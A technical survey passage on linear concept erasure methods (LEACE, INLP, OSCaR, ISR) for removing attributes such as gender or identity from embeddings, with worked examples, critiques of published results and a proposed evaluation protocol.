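Whitening leads to the same formula in three steps, with W = Σxx^(−1/2):

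1. Whiten the data by computing W(x − μ). Every direction now has variance 1, and the covariance with z is Wg.
2. Project orthogonally, deleting the direction Wg.
3. Multiply by W⁻¹ to undo the whitening, and add μ.

An orthogonal projection is the best choice in step 2 because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated. With more than two groups, step 2 deletes all the directions spanned by the columns of WΣxz. If some directions have no variance, Σxx has no inverse, so the method uses a pseudoinverse instead and leaves those directions unchanged.

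*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) connects LEACE to activation steering, which edits a generative model's internal vectors while it produces text or images. A standard steering method removes a concept by subtracting each vector's component along the difference in means. The paper proves that this edit is identical to LEACE if the data have mean zero and are white. More generally, when the data are centred, the two edits agree whenever g lies along one of their principal axes. Otherwise the steering edit still stops any linear classifier from reading the attribute, but it moves the vectors further than necessary.

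### Four points

*LEACE* includes a small dataset that, with its two coordinates swapped to match the earlier example, has exactly the leaning cloud's covariance. The height x₂ and the attribute z are each independently 1 or −1 at random, and the horizontal coordinate is their sum, x₁ = x₂ + z, which gives four equally likely points. The mean is zero, Σxx has rows (2,1) and (1,1), and g is (1,0).

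The inverse of Σxx has rows (1,−1) and (−1,2). This gives

gᵀΣxx⁻¹x = x₁ − x₂ and gᵀΣxx⁻¹g = 1

so the formula gives the oblique projection from the earlier example, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). The orthogonal projection sends it to (0, x₂).

| Original point | z | After LEACE | Squared change | After orthogonal projection | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 4 |
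| (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 0 |
| (−2, −1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 4 |
| Mean | | | 1 | | 2 |

Both edits merge points that had different values of z, so no linear classifier can recover the attribute from either result. In this dataset, nonlinear classifiers can't recover it either, which is unusual.

The horizontal coordinate x₁ is the sum of the attribute z and a copy of the height x₂. The orthogonal projection deletes both. LEACE's slanted edit moves the points less because it subtracts only x₁ − x₂, which here is exactly z, and keeps the copy of the height.

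The whitening matrix W has rows (2,−1)/√5 and (−1,3)/√5. It maps the four points, which form a slanted parallelogram, to the corners of a square at (3,1)/√5, (−1,3)/√5, (1,−3)/√5 and (−3,−1)/√5. The direction to delete is Wg = (2,−1)/√5, which is parallel to two sides of the square. Deleting it merges (3,1)/√5 and (−1,3)/√5 at (1,2)/√5, and undoing the whitening maps that point to (1,1), as in the table.

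### When the choice of range matters

In the example, LEACE moves the vectors a shorter distance but keeps no more information, because (x₂, x₂) and (0, x₂) both contain the height and nothing else. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a general version of this. If two projections have the same kernel, new linear models trained on their outputs make identical predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum and no penalty on large weights. This is because an invertible linear map converts one set of edited vectors into the other. So for training such models, LEACE, SAL and Mean Projection are interchangeable as long as they delete the same directions.

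The range matters if nobody retrains the model. Suppose an existing classifier uses the horizontal coordinate as its score. The orthogonal projection makes this score zero for every input, while LEACE changes it to x₂, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the original score. Holsteg and colleagues point out that language models usually aren't retrained, since retraining even the last layer is often too expensive.

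The range also matters if training penalises large weights. To output x₂ from (0, x₂), a model needs the weights (0,1), whose squares sum to 1. It can output x₂ from (x₂, x₂) with the weights (½,½), whose squares sum to ½, so the same penalty restricts the model less.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), however, uses only orthogonal projections, aiming to preserve the distances between embeddings. In the four-point example, (0,1) and (0,−1) start 2 apart and stay 2 apart after the orthogonal projection, but end up 2.8 apart after LEACE. The points (2,1) and (−2,−1) start 4.5 apart and end up 2 apart after the orthogonal projection and 2.8 apart after LEACE. An orthogonal projection never lengthens a distance, but it can shorten one a lot, and which edit distorts distances more depends on the pair.

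The lengthening caused trouble when *LEACE* edited every layer of a language model. The vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. If the edit increases the total variance, *LEACE* now averages its matrix with the orthogonal projection, using weights that restore the original variance. The result still satisfies PΣxz = 0, because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy this condition also satisfies it. Numerical error probably contributed to the growth, since LEACE splits x into uncorrelated kept and removed parts, and so with exact arithmetic it could not have increased the variance on the fitting data.

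### Cutoffs and rankings

Linear guardedness covers convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. For example, if one group has ten people at 0 on a line and the other has nine at 1 and one at −9, both groups have a mean of 0. The data are therefore linearly guarded, and logistic regression will make the same prediction for everyone. Yet a cutoff at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 people correctly. He et al. point out that equal means also don't make every linear score uninformative for ranking, as measured by AUROC. In this example, position on the line has an AUROC of 0.9.

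The single outlier at −9 causes the problem, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues designed their median-based projection for such cases. It uses each group's Tukey median, a point chosen so that any flat boundary through it leaves as many of the group's points as possible on both sides. After the projection, every linear classifier must make at least m/(d + 1) errors, where m is the size of the smaller group and d is the number of dimensions. For 7,500 male-leaning and 7,500 female-leaning words in 300 dimensions, this guarantees only 25 errors out of 15,000, and no single projection could guarantee more for the worst possible arrangement of points. Real word vectors are much easier to handle than that worst case, and a linear classifier was 50.6% accurate on these two groups after one ordinary Mean Projection.

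Exact guardedness rules out a perfect linear classifier, because it makes the group means equal, and a boundary with one group entirely on each side would put the means on opposite sides. Approximate guardedness rules out much less, as Ravfogel and colleagues show in their analysis of log loss. A classifier that always gives the correct group a probability of 0.51 classifies every example correctly, but its loss is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 of a coin flip.

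They therefore give a second definition, based on accuracy, which leads to a guarantee about decisions. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and that no linear classifier predicts the attribute with more than 52% accuracy. Then no linear yes-or-no decision can favour one group by more than 4 percentage points. If one did, we could use it to guess the group and be right more than 52% of the time. This holds even if the groups are very unequal within each task class. But LEACE doesn't enforce the 52% limit, so we would have to check it separately, and testing a few classifiers can't show that it holds for all linear classifiers.

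### New data and nonlinear classifiers

The edit makes the means equal on the data used to fit it. On new data, the estimate of g is slightly off, so some of the difference in means remains. He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using four image networks and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the fitting data, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. That result was guaranteed, so this common check does not measure leakage on new data. On photographs of people who were not in the fitting data, linear probes reached average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the network.

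They also estimate how large the leftover is. Measured in whitened coordinates, the squared difference between the group means on new data is roughly

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

where n is the number of fitting examples, d is the length of the vectors and p is the share with the attribute. If the original difference was large compared with the estimation error, its size drops out of the formula. Making some assumptions about the shape of the groups, they convert this into a rough ceiling on the AUROC of a linear classifier. With vectors of length 768 and 10,000 examples split evenly, the ceiling is about 0.65. It rises to 0.82 if only 5% of the examples have the attribute, and falls to 0.55 with 100,000 evenly split examples. A real attacker would do worse, because they would have to estimate the leftover direction from data of their own. Even so, a few thousand examples are too few for a rare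 attribute.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. If one group sits at (1,1) and (−1,−1) and the other at (1,−1) and (−1,1), both means are zero, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. On the new CelebA photographs, small neural networks still recovered the attributes after LEACE, with average AUROCs of 0.863 to 0.903.

### Free-form LEACE

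LEACE is the smallest edit among affine maps. EleutherAI later derived free-form LEACE, the smallest edit when r can be any function of x. It is still designed only to achieve linear guardedness.

Let f(x) be the average of z among inputs with representation x. For a two-valued attribute, this is the probability that z = 1 given x. Any function of x has the same covariance with f(x) as with z, because the part of z that x can't predict averages out. So the edited vector must be uncorrelated with f(x), and the closest such vector is again a regression residual:

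r(x) = x − Σxz Σff⁺ (f(x) − E[z])

where Σff is the covariance matrix of f(x), ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse and E[z] is the mean of z. LEACE has the same form, with the best linear prediction of z in place of f.

The extra freedom can reduce how much the data has to change, even in one dimension. Suppose x is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and z = 1 when x is positive. LEACE has to delete the only dimension, which sends every point to 0 at a mean squared change of 5. Free-form LEACE subtracts 2 from the positive values and adds 2 to the negative ones, so both groups end up at −1 and 1. The mean squared change is 4, and the points within each group keep their order.

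In practice, one must estimate f, which is difficult in hundreds of dimensions. EleutherAI suggest training a neural network on a large dataset, but their demonstration uses a toy problem in which f has an exact formula. The guarantee also depends on the estimate. If the network's probabilities are overconfident or underconfident, the edited vectors will remain correlated with z.

We can make the edit even smaller if we know the true label of every input when we edit. EleutherAI show that the smallest edit for two equally large groups then shifts each group halfway towards the other's mean. For the earlier leaning cloud with group means (−0.5,0) and (0.5,0), the mean squared change is 0.25, compared with 1 for LEACE and 2 for the orthogonal projection.

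The disadvantage is that the shift depends on the label. If the original values are whole numbers and the group means differ by 0.6, one group ends up 0.3 above whole numbers and the other 0.3 below, which a nonlinear classifier can easily detect. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on vectors edited this way often extracted the attribute better than networks trained on the originals. LEACE and free-form LEACE can't add information about z, because they compute the new vector from x alone.

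### Erasure as one kind of subspace correction

Except for the matrix of zeros, every edit in this section that guards the attribute moves a vector only within the subspace spanned by the columns of Σxz, so each is a subspace correction. This includes free-form LEACE, which shifts points along the subspace without having to delete it. These edits are also linear concept erasure because they must reduce the covariance between the representation and z to zero.

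Hard debiasing may not meet that requirement, because it deletes a direction estimated from ten word pairs, and nothing ensures that this direction contains Σxz. Other corrections keep the attribute on purpose. For example, gender must stay readable for a translation system to get "she" and "he" right, so a correction meant to stop the system from associating either with nursing should change only the link between gender and occupation.

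## Measuring what was removed and what was damaged

Evaluating an edited representation requires measuring both leakage, which is how much of the attribute a probe can still recover, and collateral damage, which is how much other information the edit destroyed. No single number measures both. Several popular tests also give good scores almost automatically because they measure the same quantity that the edit sets to zero.

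### Probes

If a probe can predict an attribute, the attribute is still there, but if it fails, we know only that this kind of classifier, with this much training data, could not find it. After INLP had left linear classifiers unable to predict gender from GloVe word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues tried nonlinear ones. An SVM with a radial kernel, which compares each new word with labelled words, could not predict gender either, but a neural network with a single hidden layer was 85.0% accurate.

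The probe must also be trained on the edited vectors. A probe trained before the edit may fail simply because the vectors have moved relative to its boundary. Accuracy means little without a baseline. If 5% of people have the attribute, always guessing "no" is 95% accurate.

A linear probe has to score 0.5 on the data that LEACE was fitted to, so the edit has to be tested on different data. He and colleagues did this with CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no labels per photograph. They fitted the edit on one group of people, trained the attackers on a second group and tested them on a third. Splitting by person prevents an attacker from identifying a celebrity in its training data and reusing that person's label. The team trained both logistic regression and a small neural network as attackers, and used whichever did better on validation data. They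 dropped 15 of the 100 planned attribute pairs because some combination of the two attributes had fewer than 100 images in at least one test set.

A probe that fails on the whole dataset may still succeed among people who share a task label, such as surgeons, so a full audit also has to test probes within each label.

### Distance, accuracy and random deletions

The simplest measure of damage is the mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors. *LEACE* plots this distance against the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT embeddings of biographies. Only LEACE reduced accuracy to chance with a small edit, though RLACE came close and INLP did not. LEACE was bound to do best on this measure because it minimises the distance among all affine edits that guard the attribute. RLACE's result is more informative, since RLACE can use only orthogonal projections.

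However, the distance an edit moves the vectors does not measure how much information it destroys. Doubling every vector moves them far without destroying any information, and deleting a direction with very little variance can erase whatever information that direction carried while barely moving them.

Accuracy on the main task is closer to what users care about, but it is hard to interpret. It may fall because the task legitimately depended on the removed attribute, and it can even rise. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to biographies represented by their word counts, the accuracy of predicting professions rose from 78.2% to 80.1%. Accuracy on one task also doesn't measure damage to others. Testing control attributes, which the edit is supposed to leave alone, can detect some of that damage. In the five-estimator comparison, these tests showed that deleting the profession subspace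 could also damage information about gender. However, researchers have to choose the controls, and they will miss damage to any attribute they don't test.

Any deletion does some damage, so the damage from deleting an attribute should be compared with the damage from a random deletion. The usual control deletes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, as *LEACE* does in its language-model experiments. This control is rather weak, because a random direction in a 768-dimensional space carries on average 1/768 of the variance, and the attribute's direction may carry far more. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a stricter control that also matches the deletion's energy, which is the total squared size of what is removed.

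The test measured how much closer an edit brought the BERT vectors of two sentences that differ in one concept. Erasing negation with LEACE shrank the distance by 3.2% at layer 3 and by 9.9% at layer 11, while matched random edits changed it by at most 0.3% at the layers reported. Erasing entailment (whether one sentence implies another) had almost no detectable effect at layer 3, where the distance shrank by only 0.1%. The paper also ran 11 checks on whether each edit affected only its own concept, and 3 failed.

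### True-positive-rate gaps in the biographies

Most fairness tests in this field use the Bias in Bios dataset. De-Arteaga and colleagues built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that start with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They inferred gender from the pronouns. A classifier has to predict the job from the rest of the biography.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. The TPR gap for occupation y is the difference between the two genders:

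gap(y) = P(ŷ = y | woman, y) − P(ŷ = y | man, y)

where ŷ is the predicted occupation. The classifier that recognised 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male ones has a gap of −0.165 for surgeons. If a recruiter used it to find surgeons, it would make an existing imbalance worse: women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified.

To get one number for all 28 occupations, researchers take the root mean square:

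RMS gap = √( (1/28) Σ gap(y)² )

The RMS gap ignores which gender does worse and gives each occupation the same weight, although the dataset has 118,400 professors and only 1,406 rappers. Small occupations also make it noisy. Suppose an occupation has 50 women and 300 men in the test set, and the classifier's underlying rate of correct predictions is 70% for both. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.07, so even a fair classifier would have an RMS gap above zero.

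*LEACE* ran this test in 2023 on vectors from BERT's last layer. Before the edit, a logistic regression classifier predicted professions with 79.3% accuracy and had an RMS gap of 0.198. Removing gender with LEACE lowered accuracy to 77.3% and the gap to 0.084. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. These results apparently come from applying the original classifier to the edited vectors, because the paper then describes refitting the classifier. The refitted classifier was 78.1% accurate, but its gap was 0.158.

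The edited vectors are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the classifier. Refitting it regained 0.8 of the 2 lost points of accuracy and undid about two thirds of the reduction in the TPR gap. The likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average vectors of all men and all women, while the TPR gap compares men and women within one occupation, so the edited vectors of female and male surgeons can still differ. The old classifier's weights were fitted to the unedited vectors. Refitting can put more weight on any remaining feature that helps to identify surgeons, including one that is more common among male surgeons.

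So the gap depends on the classifier as well as the vectors. The 0.084 gap applies to someone who keeps an existing classifier and applies the edit to its inputs. Someone who publishes the edited vectors for others to train on should expect a gap closer to 0.158, a reduction of only 20%.

INLP seems to do better on the TPR gap. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on biographies encoded with BERT, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 with the final classifier retrained. But accuracy dropped from 80.9% to 75.2%, because they used 300 gender classifiers and so deleted up to 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions. They also trained each gender classifier within a single profession, which directly targets the differences that the TPR gap measures. The experiment cannot separate the effect of training within professions from the effect of deleting so many dimensions.

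### The word association test

Word vectors have no built-in task, so researchers often measure bias in them with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan and colleagues adapted it in 2017 from a psychological test that infers people's associations from their response times (*Are We Consistently Biased?*, 2019). WEAT uses the similarity between word vectors instead.

The test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of comparison words, A and B, such as career and family words. The association of a word w is its average cosine similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

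s(w) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

The WEAT score S is the average of s over X minus its average over Y. Dividing S by the standard deviation of s over all target words gives an effect size.

For example, suppose s is 0.10 for John, 0.06 for Paul, −0.08 for Amy and −0.04 for Joan. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, so S = 0.14. The standard deviation is 0.073, which gives an effect size of 1.9. To test for significance, WEAT reassigns the names to two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often S is at least 0.14. Four names allow only six assignments, and only the original one reaches 0.14, so p = 1/6. With eight names per group there are 12,870 assignments, and p can be as low as 0.00008.

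If all vectors have length 1, the score simplifies to a product of two differences in means:

S = (mean of X − mean of Y) · (mean of A − mean of B)

An edit that makes the average vectors for male and female names equal therefore brings S to roughly zero, whatever else the vectors still encode. The result also depends on who picks the words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, so the test can overstate bias as well as miss it.

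### Why gendered words still cluster

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much gender information can survive in vectors that look debiased. They took word2vec vectors after hard debiasing and excluded words that are gendered by definition. From the remaining words, they selected the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning according to the original vectors. They then sorted these 1,000 words into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the gender labels with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards.

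After the gender direction was deleted, a nonlinear SVM trained on 1,000 gendered words classified 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before. Accuracy stayed high because deleting one direction barely changes the similarity between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Debiased vectors can fail WEAT as well as the cluster test, depending on which words are used. Hard debiasing worked well on explicitly gendered words such as "girl" and "her", so Gonen and Goldberg used first names instead. They still found a significant association in all three WEAT tests. The p-values were 0 for career and family words, 0.00016 for mathematics and art, and 0.0467 for science and art.

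INLP is a clearer case of passing WEAT without removing all gender information. On GloVe, the same three tests gave p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761 after INLP, and the overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%. But a neural network could still predict gender from the edited embeddings with 85.0% accuracy.

Gonen and Goldberg also proposed measuring a word's bias as the share of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned male or female. Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to the 100 nearest neighbours of each profession and found that the share correlated with the profession's original bias at 0.852 before INLP and 0.734 after. They point out that this is hard to interpret as bias, because if scientific words originally leaned male, "chemist" will have many male-leaning neighbours as long as it stays close to other scientific words. An edit could lower that share only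 by moving "chemist" away from them, which would damage its meaning.

### Removing principal components one at a time

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, studied how these measures change as an edit deletes more directions. They applied principal component analysis to the vector differences within gendered word pairs in GloVe, word2vec and FastText. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for almost 80% and the first ten for over 93%. They then deleted the components both cumulatively, so that the third step removed the first three, and singly, so that the third step removed only the third.

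They tracked four quantities:

- Direct bias is the average size of neutral words' components along the gender direction.
- WEAT measures associations between sets of words.
- Displacement is the average distance between a word's old and new vectors.
- Neighbour stability is the share of a word's nearest neighbours that stay the same.

Deleting the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three embeddings, while deleting any other component on its own had a negligible effect. Deleting any single component changed WEAT little. Under cumulative deletion, WEAT rose and fell in ways that varied between embeddings, while displacement grew steadily and neighbour stability declined overall. Deleting the first component caused the largest geometric change, but deleting later ones added to it.

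The direct bias curve was almost bound to fall, because direct bias measures words along nearly the same direction that the first step deletes. Displacement can only grow, because the squared distance a vector moves is the sum of its squared components along the deleted directions, and each deletion adds a term. The curves for WEAT and neighbour stability are more informative. They suggest that deleting more pair-based components damages the vectors without reliably reducing the associations. Kresin and colleagues scaled the measures to a common range, so their plots show when each measure changes but not by how much. They also did not test the deletion of random directions, so it is unclear whether the later gender components do more harm than arbitrary ones.

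### Identity in image encoders

Gender has two values in these datasets, but a face database may contain thousands of people, and those whose identity must be removed are usually not in the data used for fitting. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) at the company Persona tested whether a linear edit can remove identity in that setting. Online services use general image encoders to find copied or manipulated pictures, and many of these services are not allowed to recognise faces while doing so.

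The attacker has to decide whether two photographs show the same person:

1. Using 320 people, the attacker trains a linear map on pairs of embeddings with known identities.
2. The attacker applies the map to two new embeddings and computes their cosine similarity.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the attacker declares a match. The team sets the threshold on 80 other people, aiming to accept 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people.
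4. On a final 80 people, the team measures the share of same-person pairs that the attacker accepts.

The edit averages each person's embeddings, subtracts the overall mean from each average, and deletes the leading singular vectors of the results. It deletes 256 directions from DINOv2 and 192 each from DINOv3, CLIP and SSCD (an encoder built for detecting copies). The embeddings have 384 to 768 dimensions, so the edit deletes between a third and a half of the space.

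The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs accepted when the attacker had 16 photographs of each training person. "Own" means the team fitted the edit on other people from the same dataset, and "other" means they fitted it on the other dataset.

| Encoder | CelebA, no edit | Own | Other | VGGFace2, no edit | Own | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
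| DINOv3 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| CLIP | 19.8 | 13.0 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| SSCD | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

By comparison, the face recognition model ArcFace reached 94.0% on CelebA. The general encoders leak far less, and the edit usually reduces the leak further. The result for CLIP on CelebA is clearly not near chance, though George and colleagues describe it that way. At chance, an attacker with no information would accept 0.01% of same-person pairs, the same rate as for any other pairs.

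Edits mostly transferred between datasets, but CLIP on VGGFace2 was an exception. When the attacker had one photograph per person, CLIP's rate was 3.5% without an edit, 0.1% with the edit from VGGFace2 itself, and 13.0% with the edit from CelebA. Deleting directions cannot add information about identity, so the increase must be either noise or a side effect of removing variation that had confused the attacker.

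Noise is a serious possibility. The CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, so a single false match gives a rate of 0.016%, which is above the target. Another experiment in the paper repeats the unedited CLIP measurement on CelebA with 16 photographs, using three random seeds instead of five, and reports 7.3% instead of 19.8%. A difference that large makes the smaller effects in the table hard to trust.

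George and colleagues also trained a neural network as the attacker. After the edit, with one photograph per person, it accepted 1.6% of same-person pairs for CLIP on CelebA, while the linear attacker accepted 11.9%. The lower figure doesn't show that the edit resists nonlinear attacks. A network of this kind can closely approximate a linear map, so the gap suggests that they had not trained it to be the strongest available attacker.

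The edit preserved most retrieval performance. On a standard copy-detection benchmark, SSCD kept 95.0% of its original recall for the top result and 96.0% for the top ten. LEACE gave almost identical figures. SSCD kept only 83% to 85% of its accuracy at classifying everyday images, a task it wasn't designed for. The other three encoders kept at least 93% of theirs.

The study lacks a comparison with 192 random directions, which also affects its explanation of the transfer results. The team compared the identity subspaces from the two datasets by finding the pair of directions, one from each subspace, that align most closely. The cosine between them was above 0.99 for every encoder, which the team takes as evidence that identity occupies a universal subspace. But two large subspaces nearly always contain a closely aligned pair. For two random subspaces of the sizes deleted here, the expected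 cosine is about 0.94 for DINOv2, 0.97 for CLIP and SSCD, and almost exactly 1 for DINOv3.

### A minimum protocol

A claim that an edit removed an attribute is credible only for specified attackers and data. Each requirement below guards against a specific error.

| Requirement | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Specify the attackers and the acceptable leakage before testing | Picking a test the edit passes by design, such as direct bias along the deleted direction |
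| Fit the edit, train the probes and test them on different people | The automatic AUROC of 0.5 on LEACE's fitting data |
| Train linear and nonlinear probes on the edited vectors and report the strongest | Calling gender gone when a linear probe is at chance and a neural network is 85.0% accurate |
| Repeat the probes within each task label | An attribute that is hidden overall but readable among surgeons |
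| Refit the task classifier | A TPR gap that returns from 0.084 to 0.158 |
| Test control attributes and tasks other than the main one | Damage that accuracy on the main task misses |
| Delete random subspaces of equal dimension and equal energy | Crediting the removal of gender for an effect that any deletion would have |
| Repeat the test on new samples and report the uncertainty | A leakage rate that is 19.8% in one run and 7.3% in another |
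| Test on data from wherever the edit will be used | An edit that works on one face dataset and raises measured leakage on another |

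## Adjusting the subspace instead of deleting it

Some facts about gender are true by definition, such as that a matriarch is a woman. Deleting the gender direction removes these facts along with the stereotypes. The OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification) paper showed this with a natural language inference model, which predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. With unedited GloVe vectors, the model gave a probability of 97% that a sentence about a matriarch entails the same sentence about a woman. After an orthogonal projection removed the gender direction from the vectors, the probability fell to 16%.

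OSCaR keeps both gender and occupation in the vectors and changes only the angle between them.

### Turning one concept away from another

Dev sets out the procedure in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment*:

1. Estimate two concept directions, v₁ and v₂. For gender this can be "he" minus "she", and for occupation the first principal component of a list of occupation words.
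2. Change to coordinates in which the first two axes span the plane containing v₁ and v₂.
3. Within that plane, rotate every word vector about the origin, by an amount that depends on its direction.
4. Change back to the original coordinates.

Everything outside the plane stays the same, so the edit touches 2 dimensions of a 300-dimensional vector.

The rotation in step 3 is graded. A vector along v₁ does not move, a vector along v₂ turns until it is perpendicular to v₁, and other vectors turn by less than v₂ does. Let θ be the angle between v₁ and v₂, and let φ be a vector's angle from v₁ on the side where v₂ lies. The new angle is

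φ′ = 90° × φ/θ if φ is at most θ

φ′ = 90° + 90° × (φ − θ)/(180° − θ) if φ is larger

On the other side of v₁, the rule is reflected through the origin, so if x moves to x′, then −x moves to −x′. The table shows the results for concepts that start 60° apart. The cosine measures how closely the part of the vector in the plane aligns with v₁.

| Angle from v₁ before | Angle after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
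|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (v₁ itself) | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 45° | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 60° (v₂ itself) | 90° | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90° | 112.5° | 0 | −0.38 |
| 120° | 135° | −0.50 | −0.71 |

If v₁ is the gender direction, the rotation removes the gender component from the occupation direction, correcting the lean that occupations share. But a word that started at 90° to v₁, with no gender component, gains one, and a word that already leaned the other way leans further. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that OSCaR does not remove every way of finding an association, and claim only that it makes the concepts as a whole perpendicular.

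The algorithm always holds the concept direction v₁ fixed and turns v₂, but published accounts differ on which concept is v₁. Rathore and colleagues use gender as v₁, so "programmer" moves and "grandpa" mostly doesn't. Dev's description of the experiments uses occupation as v₁ and he–she as v₂, which would hold occupations fixed and turn the gendered words. The two directions end up perpendicular either way, but anyone reproducing the results has to choose which concept is v₁, because that determines which words move most.

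Because the rotation is graded, it can adjust words that nobody listed, such as first names that are statistically male or female. The rotation is also continuous, so a language model can include it as a step during fine-tuning.

### Testing for information that should stay

OSCaR is meant to keep legitimate gender information, so its developers used two tests that measure whether it does. WEAT* is the word association test with words that are gendered by definition on both sides, so a high score is good. The Sentence Inference Retention Test (SIRT) measures how reliably an inference model predicts entailment for sentence pairs like the one about the matriarch, in which the second sentence follows from the first by definition.

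On GloVe, OSCaR lowered the ordinary WEAT score for gender and occupations from 1.768 to 0.235. It kept 91.1% of the valid entailments in SIRT, while projection kept 86.5% and INLP, which deletes dozens of classifier directions, kept 79.3%. The matriarch sentence is an extreme case, since projection kept most entailments of this kind.

INLP removed stereotypes better than OSCaR did. As Rathore and colleagues describe it, the test uses over a million sentence pairs in which an occupation such as "doctor" in the first sentence is replaced by "man" or "woman" in the second. The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so any answer other than "neutral" counts as bias. INLP scored 53.9 on neutrality and OSCaR scored 41.4. OSCaR's score was therefore about 12 points lower than INLP's on this test, though it was about 12 points higher on valid entailments.

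### Repeating the rotation around a better centre

One pass of OSCaR does not always make the two concept directions perpendicular. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization* (2023), Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues represent a concept by two opposite word lists, such as male and female terms, and define its direction as the difference between the lists' average vectors. They ran OSCaR on gender and pleasantness, then recomputed both directions from the edited vectors. The dot product of the two directions, which is zero when they are perpendicular, rose from 0.029 to 0.128 after one pass and to 0.667 after ten.

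The trouble is that OSCaR rotates vectors about the origin. If the words that define both concepts lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, they all turn by similar amounts, and the two differences swing round together instead of moving apart. Iterative subspace rectification (ISR) moves the centre of rotation:

1. Average each of the four word lists and compute the two concept directions.
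2. Average the four averages, and subtract this centre from every word vector.
3. Apply OSCaR's graded rotation.
4. Add the centre back.
5. Recompute the directions from the edited vectors and repeat.

The dot product fell to 0.007 after one pass and rounded to zero from the third pass onward. Aboagye and colleagues used ten passes but found that two to four are usually enough.

Over the same ten passes, the WEAT score for gender and pleasantness fell from 0.610 to 0.026. This drop was almost guaranteed, because WEAT uses nearly the same dot product that ISR drives to zero. Aboagye and colleagues also ran a harder test, which they note is rare in this field. They built longer word lists for eight pairs of concepts, fitted each edit on a random half of the words, and measured WEAT on the other half.

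The self-association score SWEAT measures how well the distinction between male and female words survives an edit. It randomly splits the male and female word lists in half, then uses WEAT to measure whether each half is still closer to the other half of its own list than to words of the opposite gender. A score near the original means the distinction is intact. The WEAT columns below are averages over the eight pairs, and the last column is the SWEAT score for gendered words after an edit involving gender (and, for the rotations, pleasantness).

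| Edit | WEAT, same words | WEAT, held-out words | SWEAT for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.77 |
| Projection | 0.28 | 0.34 | 1.27 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.36 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| INLP | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OSCaR, one pass | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.59 |
| OSCaR, repeated | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| ISR | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.77 |

ISR does much better than the other methods on the words used to fit it, but about as well as a single projection on held-out words. A method based on projection had the lowest held-out score in five of the eight pairs, repeated OSCaR in two and ISR in one. Aboagye and colleagues suggest that any split into fitted and held-out words is noisy because some words are irreplaceable in defining a concept. That is a fair point about the test, but any system that uses the vectors will also have to handle words outside the lists. ISR clearly succeeded in keeping the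 whole distinction between male and female words, as the last column shows.

ISR also lowered measured bias in language models that encode whole sentences. SEAT, the sentence version of WEAT, puts the test words into templates such as "this is a [word]". RoBERTa's average absolute effect size over six gender tests fell from 0.940 to 0.385 with ISR, compared with 0.603 for repeated OSCaR and 0.823 for INLP. BERT's average fell from 0.620 to 0.190 with ISR and 0.204 with INLP. Repeated OSCaR raised it to 1.056 because it reversed the stereotypes in four of the six tests, making those scores strongly negative.

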